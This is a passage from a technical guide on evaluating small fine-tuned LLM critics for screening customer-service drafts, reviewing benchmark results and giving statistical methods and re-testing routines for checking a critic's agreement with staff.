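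These figures for MT Bench and Auto-J Eval leave out pairs that people called a tie. When the researchers included ties, and let the critic declare one by giving both answers the same score, the 7B critic agreed with people on 50.45% of MT Bench pairs and 54.96% of Auto-J Eval pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them on 60.38% and 52.80%, respectively. Anyone comparing drafts that are often equally good should include ties when testing a critic.

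### Shepherd, and the trouble with grading critiques

Shepherd writes critiques without scores, so Wang and colleagues tested whether its critiques were better than those of other models. They used 352 question-and-answer items, with 50 from each of six public datasets and 52 from recent Reddit discussions. GPT-4 and human raters separately chose the better of two critiques of the same answer, or said that neither was significantly better.

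| Shepherd's win rate against | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, an open general model | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| SelFee 7B, an earlier critic | 53.0% | 59.7% |
| ChatGPT | 56.0% | 49.6% |

The margin of error on each figure is about 5 points. People therefore saw no overall difference between Shepherd and ChatGPT, and GPT-4's preference for Shepherd is only slightly larger than chance could explain. GPT-4 was also used to choose which version of Shepherd to release, which may have biased its judgments slightly in Shepherd's favour.

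The average combines very different results across datasets. People preferred Shepherd's critiques 66.3% of the time on the Reddit questions, but only 38.0% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The Reddit questions were newer than ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers take the result as a sign that Shepherd generalises. But Shepherd was trained on Reddit discussions, so this was also the test most like its training data.

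GPT-4 did worse when it graded critiques one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 4 or more was supposed to mean that the critique was right about whether the answer was correct. People gave Alpaca's critiques average scores between 2.61 and 2.96 on the seven datasets, because they often praised wrong answers. GPT-4 gave them between 4.24 and 5.27. (The paper also prints an overall average of the human scores for each model, but ChatGPT's is higher than all seven scores that went into it, so those averages are best ignored.)

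In one example, a football team plays 22 games and wins 8 more than it loses, so it wins 15. The answer given was 22. The critique called this correct, then calculated a total of 14. GPT-4 had been given the right answer, but it still scored the critique 5 for clearly stating that the answer was wrong, even though the critique had called it correct.

In the other example, someone asked for papers whose authors share the same full name, and the answer linked to searches for Frank Frank, John John and William William. Only Shepherd objected. GPT-4 gave it a 2, but gave SelFee a 6 and ChatGPT a 4 for accepting the answer. When a grader misses an error like this, its score for a critic that caught the error will be too low.

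GPT-4 also gave high scores to stock advice that people did not rate highly, such as SelFee's frequent suggestion to add more examples, even to answers that already had plenty. The researchers recommend asking GPT-4 to choose between two critiques, since its choices were closer to people's than its scores were. However, the human raters had an advantage in the scoring test because they saw all the critiques of an answer side by side.

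### Newer tests, and the strength of untuned models

Later tests have moved towards questions with a definite answer. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Xu and colleagues, who made FARE, published these scores in 2025. They are consistent accuracies, for which random choice scores 25%:

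| Judge | Fine-tuned as a critic? | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene 8B | Yes | 21% |
| RISE-Judge 7B | Yes | 45% |
| RM-R1 14B | Yes | 47% |
| CompassJudger 14B | Yes | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52% |
| FARE-8B | Yes | 56% |
| gpt-oss-20B | No | 59% |
| FARE-20B | Yes | 64% |
| GPT-5 | No | 85% |

Qwen3-8B, an ordinary open model, beat every small critic in the comparison except the two FARE models. CompassJudger scored lower than Qwen3-8B despite having nearly twice as many parameters. Atla Selene did worse than random choice, which can happen when a critic often changes its verdict after the order of the answers is swapped.

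Fine-tuning helped some of these critics. J1-8B scored ten points higher than the Llama model it was trained from. But a newer general model scored higher still without being fine-tuned as a critic, so a critic's age and starting model can matter more than its fine-tuning.

Even FARE-8B's lead over Qwen3-8B is uncertain. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which gives each score a margin of about 5 points, and the lead is 3.4. The case for fine-tuning is stronger on more specialised tasks:

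| Task | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better tool call | 64.78 | 80.33 | 61.33 | 76.67 | 75.78 |
| Finding the faulty step in a mathematical solution | 56.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Checking difficult answers against a reference | 70.9 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, so comparing the two shows the effect of the training most directly. FARE-20B scored about 15 points higher on tool calls and 10 points higher on faulty steps, enough to match GPT-5.

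General models have improved again since then. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a starting score of 93.5% on JudgeBench for Kimi-K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The starting scores are 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, 81.2% for Qwen3.5-4B and 56.5% for Qwen3.5-2B. None of these models is a dedicated critic. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives Qwen3.6-27B an average of 84.0% over the benchmark's four subjects, about seven points lower than in *JudgeProfile*. Differences in prompts and scoring rules can change a model's result by that much.

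These scores aren't directly comparable with FARE's. The smallest model in *JudgeProfile* scored 48.1%, about what random guessing would score if each pair counts once, so the figures are probably plain accuracies. Each figure also matches a whole number of pairs out of 154, the size of the benchmark's knowledge section, so the scores may cover only that section.

Accuracy in each order can still be roughly converted to accuracy in both orders. A judge that is right on 81.2% of pairs in each order must be right in both orders on at least 81.2 + 81.2 − 100 = 62.4% of them. By this estimate, an untuned 4-billion-parameter model from 2026 probably beats FARE-8B and may match FARE-20B. For questions with definite answers, the newest general model that fits on the user's machine is therefore a sensible first choice of critic.

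High scores on such questions don't carry over to judging preferences. On Arena-Expert, which uses people's votes between chatbot answers, Kimi-K3 started at only 59.0%, and Gemma-4-31B, the best of the larger models listed, at 66.4%. The order of the models also changes between benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges on three benchmarks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all of them. These averages don't measure how well critics handle each other's formats or pairs designed to fool them.

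### Small general models on correctness and quality

Of the 16 small untuned models tested in SLMJury, Phi-4 was the best at checking answers against a reference, averaging 89.55% across easy and hard material. The top models correctly judged 92–97% of mathematics answers, but only 76–80% of those from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When it had to reply at once, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 95.9% of mathematics answers and 58.7% of general reasoning ones.

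Reasoning before giving a verdict improved some results and worsened others. On WinoGrande, where a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.43% with an immediate verdict and 94.55% when it reasoned first. On mathematics, immediate verdicts were better for 8 of the 13 models that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways. When a reference answer is available, checking an answer may only require comparing two numbers, and further reasoning can lead the model away from the right verdict.

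The high accuracies are also partly due to the generators. One of the two models that wrote the answers solved 95.45% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other solved 82.49%. A judge that called every GSM8K answer correct would therefore have been right about 89% of the time.

Scoring quality was harder. Laddha and colleagues had the models score 1,600 article summaries and compared the results with human scores using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Phi-4 was best again, at 0.52. The top models did better on coherence (0.53–0.62) than on fluency (0.36–0.42), so a small model's ability to judge coherence doesn't show that it can judge fluency.

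For conversations, the reference scores came from two much larger models instead of people. Phi-4's agreement with them fell to 0.21, while Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, reached 0.57. A team that wants to check facts and score tone may need two different models, or at least two separate tests.

### A small critic trained on people's own scores

General models have no information about how strictly a particular team uses its scale. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on one team's scores. They wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, based on its website, and had seven small models answer each one. Experts gave every answer two sets of scores from −2 to 2 on six criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness.

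The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. On an ordered scale, a three-point gap counts as more disagreement than a one-point gap.

The small critic reached 0.577, compared with 0.246 for GPT-5-mini, the best of the commercial models tested, and 0.205 for the larger GPT-5.2-chat. The paper's abstract gives the critic's lead as 0.23, but the numbers in its table differ by 0.33. Much of the critic's success came from simple changes to the training examples. Wang and Lee reworded the instructions, shuffled the order of question, answer and context, and hid some words at random. Without these changes, the critic reached only about 0.43.

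However, the test has a serious flaw. The researchers set aside 10% of the data for testing only after making the altered copies. Different copies of the same answer could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and the critic may have remembered some of the scores. The researchers should have split the data by question before making any copies.

The commercial models were also at a disadvantage because they weren't trained on the experts' scores. Adding a few examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's alpha from 0.196 to 0.010 and GPT-5.2-chat's from 0.205 to 0.047. Alpha penalises a grader that ranks answers correctly but is always one point too generous, and a few hundred examples are enough to teach a critic how generous the annotators are. That is useful to a team that wants its own standards applied, but it doesn't show that the small critic understands the answers better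 than GPT-5.2. The results also omit the agreement between the two sets of human scores, which would show how much room is left for improvement above 0.577.

### How to run an agreement check

No published figure comes from the kettle shop's own letters, so the shop has to measure agreement itself. It can use the few hundred real drafts that it kept out of training. The check takes two members of staff a few days:

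1. **Choose the drafts at random.** Take one draft per customer message, because several answers to the same question tend to share the same problems and count for less than their number suggests.
2. **Have two people judge every draft separately.** Neither should see the other's scores or the critic's. Work out how often they agree, then have them settle their differences.
3. **Run the critic exactly as it will run in use.** Keep the prompt, temperature and quantisation the same, and count unreadable outputs as errors.
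4. **Compare the critic with a constant answer.** Find out what the shop would score by giving every draft the most common verdict.
5. **Count the two kinds of error separately.** Sending a bad reply and holding back a good one have different costs.
6. **Work out the margin of error** before deciding anything.

People often disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts agreed with a model's verdict on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. Two people agreed only 64.7% of the time in a study of similar judgements, so 71.9% is not necessarily poor. But 32 comparisons give a margin of error of about 16 points, so the experts' true rate of agreement with the model could be below 60% or above 85%.

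A critic can be right less often than a constant answer. On one English test in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), always giving the most common label was right 65.4% of the time, while the best of the 12 judges was right 59.6% of the time. The judges did better than the constant answer on F1 averaged over the possible labels, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Unreadable outputs also have to be counted, since only 31.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs on this test were valid.

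For scores from 1 to 5, the shop should also subtract the staff's average score from the critic's. In *BenGER*, lenient judges scored answers written by language models 6 to 18 points above the human average. A shop can often correct a steady difference like that by changing the score it requires before sending a draft.

#### How many drafts to check

If the critic agrees with staff on a share *p* of *n* drafts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

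±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% ranges for Prometheus's 45 items come from the usual method for a correlation *r*, which converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(*n* − 3), and converts the two results back to correlations.

| Drafts checked | Margin if agreement is 80% | Range if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 0.39 to 0.75 |
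| 100 | ±8 points | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.56 to 0.64 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many drafts. About 100 drafts will reveal a critic that doesn't work, and about 300 are enough for most decisions about whether to use one. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, needed only about 80 human ratings to build an automatic grader from existing measures and model judgements, but testing a grader reliably takes more. On a travel-planning task with 72 rated items, their grader's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.365 ± 0.08 over five runs, and an ordinary prompted judge's was 0.276 ± 0.19.

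#### A worked example

Suppose the staff judge 300 drafts and would send 240 of them. The critic's verdicts, with a score of 4 or more meaning "send", turn out like this:

| | Critic: send | Critic: hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: send | 225 | 15 |
| Staff: hold back | 18 | 42 |

The critic agrees with staff on 267 of 300 drafts, or 89%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. This is clearly better than the 80% that approving every draft would have scored. Its kappa is 0.65. Of the 243 drafts it would send, 18 (7.4%) are bad, compared with 20% if nobody checked.

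The critic also missed 18 of the 60 bad drafts. It caught 70%, with a margin of error of nearly 12 points because this figure is based on 60 drafts, not 300. If the main purpose is to catch bad replies, the shop should add more of them to the test and report the share caught separately, since the extra drafts would distort the overall agreement.

Whether 18 missed drafts and 15 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) chose GPT-5.4 as its judge, although its kappa with legal experts was 0.715 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 0.726. GPT-5.4 made 1.3 wrongful rejections for every wrongful pass, while the stricter Gemini and Claude judges made more than three. An answer had to pass every item on a list, so a judge that leaned towards rejection would have failed many good answers.

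#### Comparing critics, and replacing people

To choose between two critics, the shop should run both on the same drafts and compare them on those where only one is right. If critic A alone is right on 30 of the 300 drafts and critic B alone on 18, A leads by 12 drafts, or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √(30 + 18) / 300, or 4.5 percentage points, so the shop can't yet be sure that A is better. The shop should include a general model with the same prompt among the candidates.

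A critic that chooses between two outputs has to judge each pair in both orders. *LLMAdBench* (2026) counts a tie as consistent only if it remains a tie after the swap.

It is tempting to save staff time by having a stronger model judge the drafts instead. That measures agreement with the stronger model, which may share the critic's mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44 on one benchmark. With *k* judges and an error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

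*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The result for those six models is 1.9. Their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time, while the individual models averaged 89%. Models from the leading companies shared fewer errors with open models than with each other, so a stronger model can still help find drafts worth a second look. But staff should make the final decision on those drafts and on a random sample of the rest.

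With three or more staff, the shop can also test whether the critic could replace one of them. *BenGER* uses the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the critic matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does. A critic that does so in most of these comparisons judges this kind of draft about as well as another colleague would, even if its raw agreement is only 75%.

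## Testing a critic on new tasks and newer models

An agreement check only shows how well a critic judges the kind of drafts used in the check. A shop that trained its critic on refund emails may later want it to judge delivery complaints, compare two drafts or check a new generator's output. Published scores have the same limitation because developers often test a critic on data built like its training data.

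### Four critics on each other's tests

Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets, changing each critic's usual prompt as little as possible. The first three tests ask which of two answers is better, and the last asks for a score:

| Model | Trained to | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
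| JudgeLM 7B | Score two answers side by side | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | Choose between two answers | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | Choose, and score single answers | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B | Score single answers | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer separately | | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Not a critic | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.636 |
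| GPT-4 | Not a critic | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but did worse at comparing pairs than random guessing among A, B and a tie, which is right about a third of the time. The prompt required feedback followed by two scores, but in training Prometheus had given only one. When it scored the two answers separately and a program compared the scores, its accuracy rose by 16 to 32 points. It still trailed GPT-3.5 on two of the three tests.

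The results may understate what Prometheus can do. The prompts printed in the paper leave out the reference answer, which Prometheus always had in training. The study also doesn't separate wrong choices from unreadable outputs, so some of the failures may be formatting errors.

The researchers conclude that critics do much worse on any form of judgement they weren't trained for. The table supports this for Prometheus, and for JudgeLM and PandaLM when they had to score single answers. But critics trained on pairs did fairly well on each other's pairs. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM. Auto-J, the only critic trained on both pairs and single answers, was the only one to come close to GPT-3.5 on Prometheus's test. For someone choosing a critic, the form of judgement it was trained on therefore matters more than whose data it was trained on.

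The same study used MT-Bench to test the critics on conversations with several turns. All four had trained on single questions and answers. They chose correctly in 48.7% to 55.2% of cases, and GPT-4 in 66.9%. Prometheus scored 53.2%, about the same as on single-turn pairs, so the extra turns may not have been its main problem. For the kettle shop, this means testing separately on conversations where the customer writes back, because the second reply has to fit what the shop promised in the first.

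### Facts, toxicity and changed instructions

A rubric is supposed to let the user decide what a critic looks for. Huang and colleagues tested this with HaluEval, which checks whether a text contains invented facts, and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic language. They ran Auto-J and Prometheus twice, once with a prompt about the quality being tested and once with the critic's usual general prompt. Both tests have two labels, so random guessing would average 50% accuracy. They searched for the cutoff score that best separated the two labels.

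| Model and prompt | Facts, answers | Facts, summaries | Facts, dialogue | Toxicity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B, specific prompt | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 77.1% (58.1) |
| Prometheus 7B, usual prompt | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 81.2% (61.9) |
| Auto-J 13B, specific prompt | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 87.4% (52.2) |
| Auto-J 13B, usual prompt | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 87.7% (51.2) |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 95.1% (80.8) |
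| GPT-4 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% (82.8) |

Prometheus did no better than chance at spotting invented facts. The toxicity accuracies are much higher, but the low F1 scores suggest that both critics often missed or misapplied the rarer label.

Telling the critics what to look for made almost no difference, and slightly lowered most of the scores. The researchers take this as a sign that the critics had lost the ability to follow instructions. In one clear exception, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9% on a test of which of two answers is safer. So a critic may respond to some changes in its instructions and ignore others, and the only way to find out which is to try them.

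Two common prompting techniques didn't help the critics either. When told to explain before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their trained format and gave the verdict first, while the general models improved by one to six points. Adding two to four worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. These drops are weaker evidence against critics than the paper suggests, because examples also cut GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

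### Is a critic just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to fine-tuning on one task, which they argue turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories and doesn't need to understand instructions. If that is all a critic does, a model that can't generate text should do the job just as well.

To test this, they trained three new models on each critic's data:

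1. Vicuna 7B, a general model based on LLaMA, learned to write its verdict as text, as an ordinary critic does.
2. The same Vicuna model learned to classify. The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a new one that outputs only a label or a score.
3. DeBERTa, an older kind of model that reads text but doesn't write it, also learned to classify. It is about 20 times smaller than Vicuna.

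| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The released critic | 82.4% | 69.0% | 53.6% | 0.864 |
| Vicuna, writing | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classifying | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the far larger models on three of the four tests. It did badly on Auto-J's test, possibly because its input is limited to 512 tokens and many of the test's items are longer. Its accuracy on PandaLM's test slightly overstates its performance, since its F1 score there was 9 points below the generative Vicuna model's.

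The three new models also agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98 and with GPT-4's at about 0.63. One would expect this of models that have learned the same patterns from the same labels.

The experiment is strong evidence about the tests but weaker evidence about the critics. If a small classifier can get 0.835 on Prometheus's test, a high score there doesn't show that a critic can apply a rubric to unfamiliar material. But a model that understands instructions and one that doesn't can get the same score on an easy test. The evidence that the critics had lost some ability comes from the cross-tests, the ignored prompts, and the same authors' finding that critics did worse than chance on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

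A small classifier may be all a team needs for a fixed task with a reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a 210-million-parameter classifier to decide whether an answer matches a reference. They used about a million answers from 36 generators, labelled by a large open model. On a sample, people agreed with that model's labels 97.5% of the time. The classifier roughly matched general models of 12 and 14 billion parameters, including on question sets left out of its training, such as TruthfulQA (98.6%) and the arithmetic set ASDiv (95.1%). It takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor.

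JudgeLM 7B did far worse on the same tests. It correctly judged 26.7% of answers to school arithmetic questions but 80.0% of answers to one set of competition problems. A critic that marks almost every answer as wrong would produce this pattern, because generators get most arithmetic questions right and most competition problems wrong. The researchers counted a score above 5 out of 10 as "correct". A different threshold might have helped, and a critic can need a new one for each new task.

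### Do later critics escape the problem?

The argument concerns critics trained on a single task. Several later critics trained on many, and their results support part of it.

FARE was trained on five forms of judgement. Its training data included tool calls, so its strong tool-call results, described earlier, mostly show the value of training a critic on the task it will judge. On two tests of general pairwise judgement, the first of which was RM-Bench, FARE-8B was no better than the untuned Qwen3-8B (79.2 against 79.9, and 63.8 against 64.8). In the same comparison by Xu and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 got 79.6% on RM-Bench but a consistent accuracy of only 19.9% on tool calls, below random choice. RM-Bench and the tool-call test both use pairs of responses, so a critic can fail when only the subject changes.

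Covering many subjects doesn't prepare a critic for a new form of judgement either. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained critics to answer yes or no about single images on six tasks, including safety. They then asked which of two images was safer. The model has 30 billion parameters and judges images, so it isn't one of the small critics covered here, but the comparison is unusually direct:

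| Version of the same model | Safety, one image (as in training) | Safety, two images (new form) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The figures are F1 scores. Supervised fine-tuning produced the better critic on the familiar form, but that critic did very poorly on the new one. Reinforcement learning kept most of its benefit on both forms. The researchers credit the reasoning that the reinforcement learning critic writes before its verdict, but the study doesn't separate the effect of that reasoning from the effect of the training method. On a second task, matching images to text, reinforcement learning beat the untrained model by only about one point on the new form.

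Other evidence suggests that the loss is avoidable. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) presents a critic that grades separate aspects of an answer, and reports average accuracies of 85% and 83% on two test sets of new tasks. The critic also handled new aspects, which the researchers attribute to the overlap between aspects. For instance, learning to judge clarity also helps a critic judge readability. A shop's rule about return postage doesn't overlap this closely with other aspects.

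*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained to judge did about as well on general benchmarks as the standard instruction-tuned version. This suggests that a model can be trained as a critic without losing its other abilities, though most of those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning rather than how well a model follows a new rubric. However, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), whose tests included Prometheus 2, found most specialised critics too limited for general use.

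The classifier argument therefore describes the critics of 2023 well but is too strong as a general rule. Supervised fine-tuning on one form of judgement is the riskiest way to train a critic. A critic trained on several forms, or with reinforcement learning, has a better chance on new tasks, but its users still have to test it on each one.

### When the generator improves

A critic can also become outdated on the same task when the generator changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by training critics on answers from weaker generators and testing them on answers from stronger ones, and vice versa.

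The study used about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems with known answers. The weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17–26% of the problems on a typical attempt, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B, solved 42–50%. Answers were paired, one right and one wrong from the same generator, so a critic couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong sets covered the same problems. GPT-4o wrote the judgements used as training examples.

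The measures are easiest to see in the results for one critic, Ministral-8B, trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO together. The figures are consistent accuracies on problems that weren't in the training data:

| | Tested on weak generators | Tested on strong generators |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Trained on weak generators | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Trained on strong generators | 58.8% | 60.9% |

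Each measure is the difference between two cells, in percentage points:

- FutureProof is how the older critic's accuracy changes when it moves to stronger generators: 53.3 − 56.7 = −3.5, using unrounded figures.
- RefreshAdvantage is the gain on strong generators from training on their answers: 60.9 − 53.3 = +7.6.
- BackCompatibility is what happens to judgements of the old generators when the new critic replaces the old one: 58.8 − 56.7 = +2.1.
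- CompatibilityShift compares the new critic's accuracy on old generators with its accuracy on new ones: 58.8 − 60.9 = −2.0.

The study repeated this for three starting models and three training recipes, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning:

| Critic and recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
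| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT and DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT and DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

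Each accuracy comes from 2,500 pairs and has a margin of error of about 2 points, so differences of a point or two could be chance. (The paper's text credits the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B with DPO, but its table of accuracies gives that critic 4.4.)

Every critic did worse on the stronger generators, but most of that drop may not come from outdated training. The untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, which suggests that a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. RefreshAdvantage better indicates whether retraining is worthwhile because it compares two critics on the same answers. It was clearly positive with DPO, alone or combined, and small with supervised fine-tuning alone.

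The training recipe affected accuracy more than the age of the data did. The Llama critic trained with both methods on weak generators judged answers from strong ones correctly 55.3% of the time, compared with 42.2% for an up-to-date critic trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The other two models showed the same pattern. A team with an old critic and a simple recipe may therefore gain more by improving the recipe than by collecting new answers.

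On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the effects were smaller. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger generators, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The right retraining schedule will therefore depend on the subject.

#### New questions

The researchers also tested each critic on fresh answers to problems that had appeared in its training data. In mathematics, 17 of the 18 critics were less accurate on new problems than on familiar ones, by up to 10.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning usually gave the smallest gap. Mistral 24B had the largest gaps but was also the most accurate critic overall. When trained with both methods on strong generators, it reached 81.3% on familiar problems and 71.1% on new ones.

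This is a further reason to split data by question, or in the shop's case by customer message, even when every test answer is new. If a team's customers keep asking the same 200 things, though, it makes sense to train on those 200.

#### Updating an old critic instead of starting again

Retraining from scratch takes longer than giving an existing critic some extra training on new answers. Singh and colleagues tried the second approach, called continual training, with DPO. They took each critic that had trained on weak generators and gave it one pass over the strong generators' answers. Consistent accuracy on strong generators was:

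| Critic | Old critic | Old critic, updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Critics retrained from scratch stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points more accurate than critics that had this update, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the update largely removes the benefit of retraining. The small numbers the paper cites for that conclusion appear to be the updated critic's gain over the old one. The update's settings also matter. When the researchers let Mistral 24B drift further from its earlier version during the update, its accuracy on strong generators fell to 62.4%, lower than with no update.

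The comparison isn't quite even, because the retrained critics were trained for three passes over the new answers and the updated ones for only one. FARE's gain from 15,000 programming pairs shows that extra training on one subject can work well, even if the original training data already covered that subject.

#### What a reference answer changes

None of these critics had a reference answer, so each had to work out which solution was right. With a reference, a change of generator seems to matter less. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left answers from ten generators out of their classifier's training data, and its accuracy on those generators fell by at most 3 points in any category. The excluded generators weren't stronger than the rest, so this doesn't directly test how the classifier would judge a better model's answers. Still, adding a reference answer takes far less work than retraining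 and is worth trying first.

### A routine for re-testing

The shop needs a few held-out sets, none of which should ever enter the training data:

1. Its original set of drafts scored by staff, which shows whether a change to the critic has damaged the work it already did well.
2. Recent messages on subjects that the critic has not met, such as late deliveries. These should come from different customers and a later period than the training data.
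3. Drafts by the new generator for the same messages as in the first set. Using the same messages means that only the answers differ.
4. A small set for every other form of judgement in use, such as pairs of drafts or conversations with several turns.
5. About 50 drafts for testing whether the critic obeys its instructions. The shop judges each one twice, once under its real refund policy and once under an altered one, for example with 14 days instead of 30. If the right verdict changes and the critic's doesn't, the critic is ignoring the policy.

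An up-to-date general model should also judge all five sets. If both models do worse on the new generator's drafts, those drafts are probably harder to judge. If only the critic does worse, its training is the more likely cause.

| What has changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| The generator, or its version | Set 3, before the new generator starts writing to customers |
| The generator's prompt | A smaller version of set 3 |
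| The subjects customers write about | Set 2, with new messages |
| The form of judgement | Set 4; treat the critic as untested until it passes |
| A shop rule or the rubric | Set 5, using the new rule |
| The critic, including its quantisation | All five sets |
| Nothing that the shop knows of | A random sample every month, in case a hosted generator has changed |

#### Reading the result

Overall agreement can mislead when the generator improves. If staff would send 80% of the old generator's drafts and 92% of the new one's, a critic that approves everything would seem to improve by 12 points. Singh and colleagues avoided this by using pairs with exactly one right answer. The shop can instead report the share of bad drafts the critic catches and the share of good drafts it holds back.

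Bad drafts also become harder to collect. If 8% of drafts are bad, finding 60 bad ones means reading about 750. The shop can get some with less work by giving the new generator a false policy, so that it writes wrong replies in its own style. These mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the shop should count them separately.

In the earlier example the critic caught 42 of 60 bad drafts, or 70%. Suppose it catches only 30 of 60 from the new generator, or 50%. The margin of error on the difference between two shares is

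±1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

Chance could explain a drop of up to about 17 points here, so the 20-point drop is probably real. If the general model's share fell only from 65% to 60%, the critic's training is the most likely cause. This sample is too small to detect a drop the size of those in the shelf-life study. Detecting a 4-point change at around 80% accuracy takes about 770 drafts from each generator.

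#### When to retrain

Before retraining the critic, the shop should rule out problems that are easier to fix. The rubric may be out of date, the reference answer may be missing, or the new generator may produce drafts longer than the critic can process. The minimum score for sending a draft may also need to change. If the general model now does as well as the critic on the new drafts and fits on the same machine, switching to it may be simpler than retraining.

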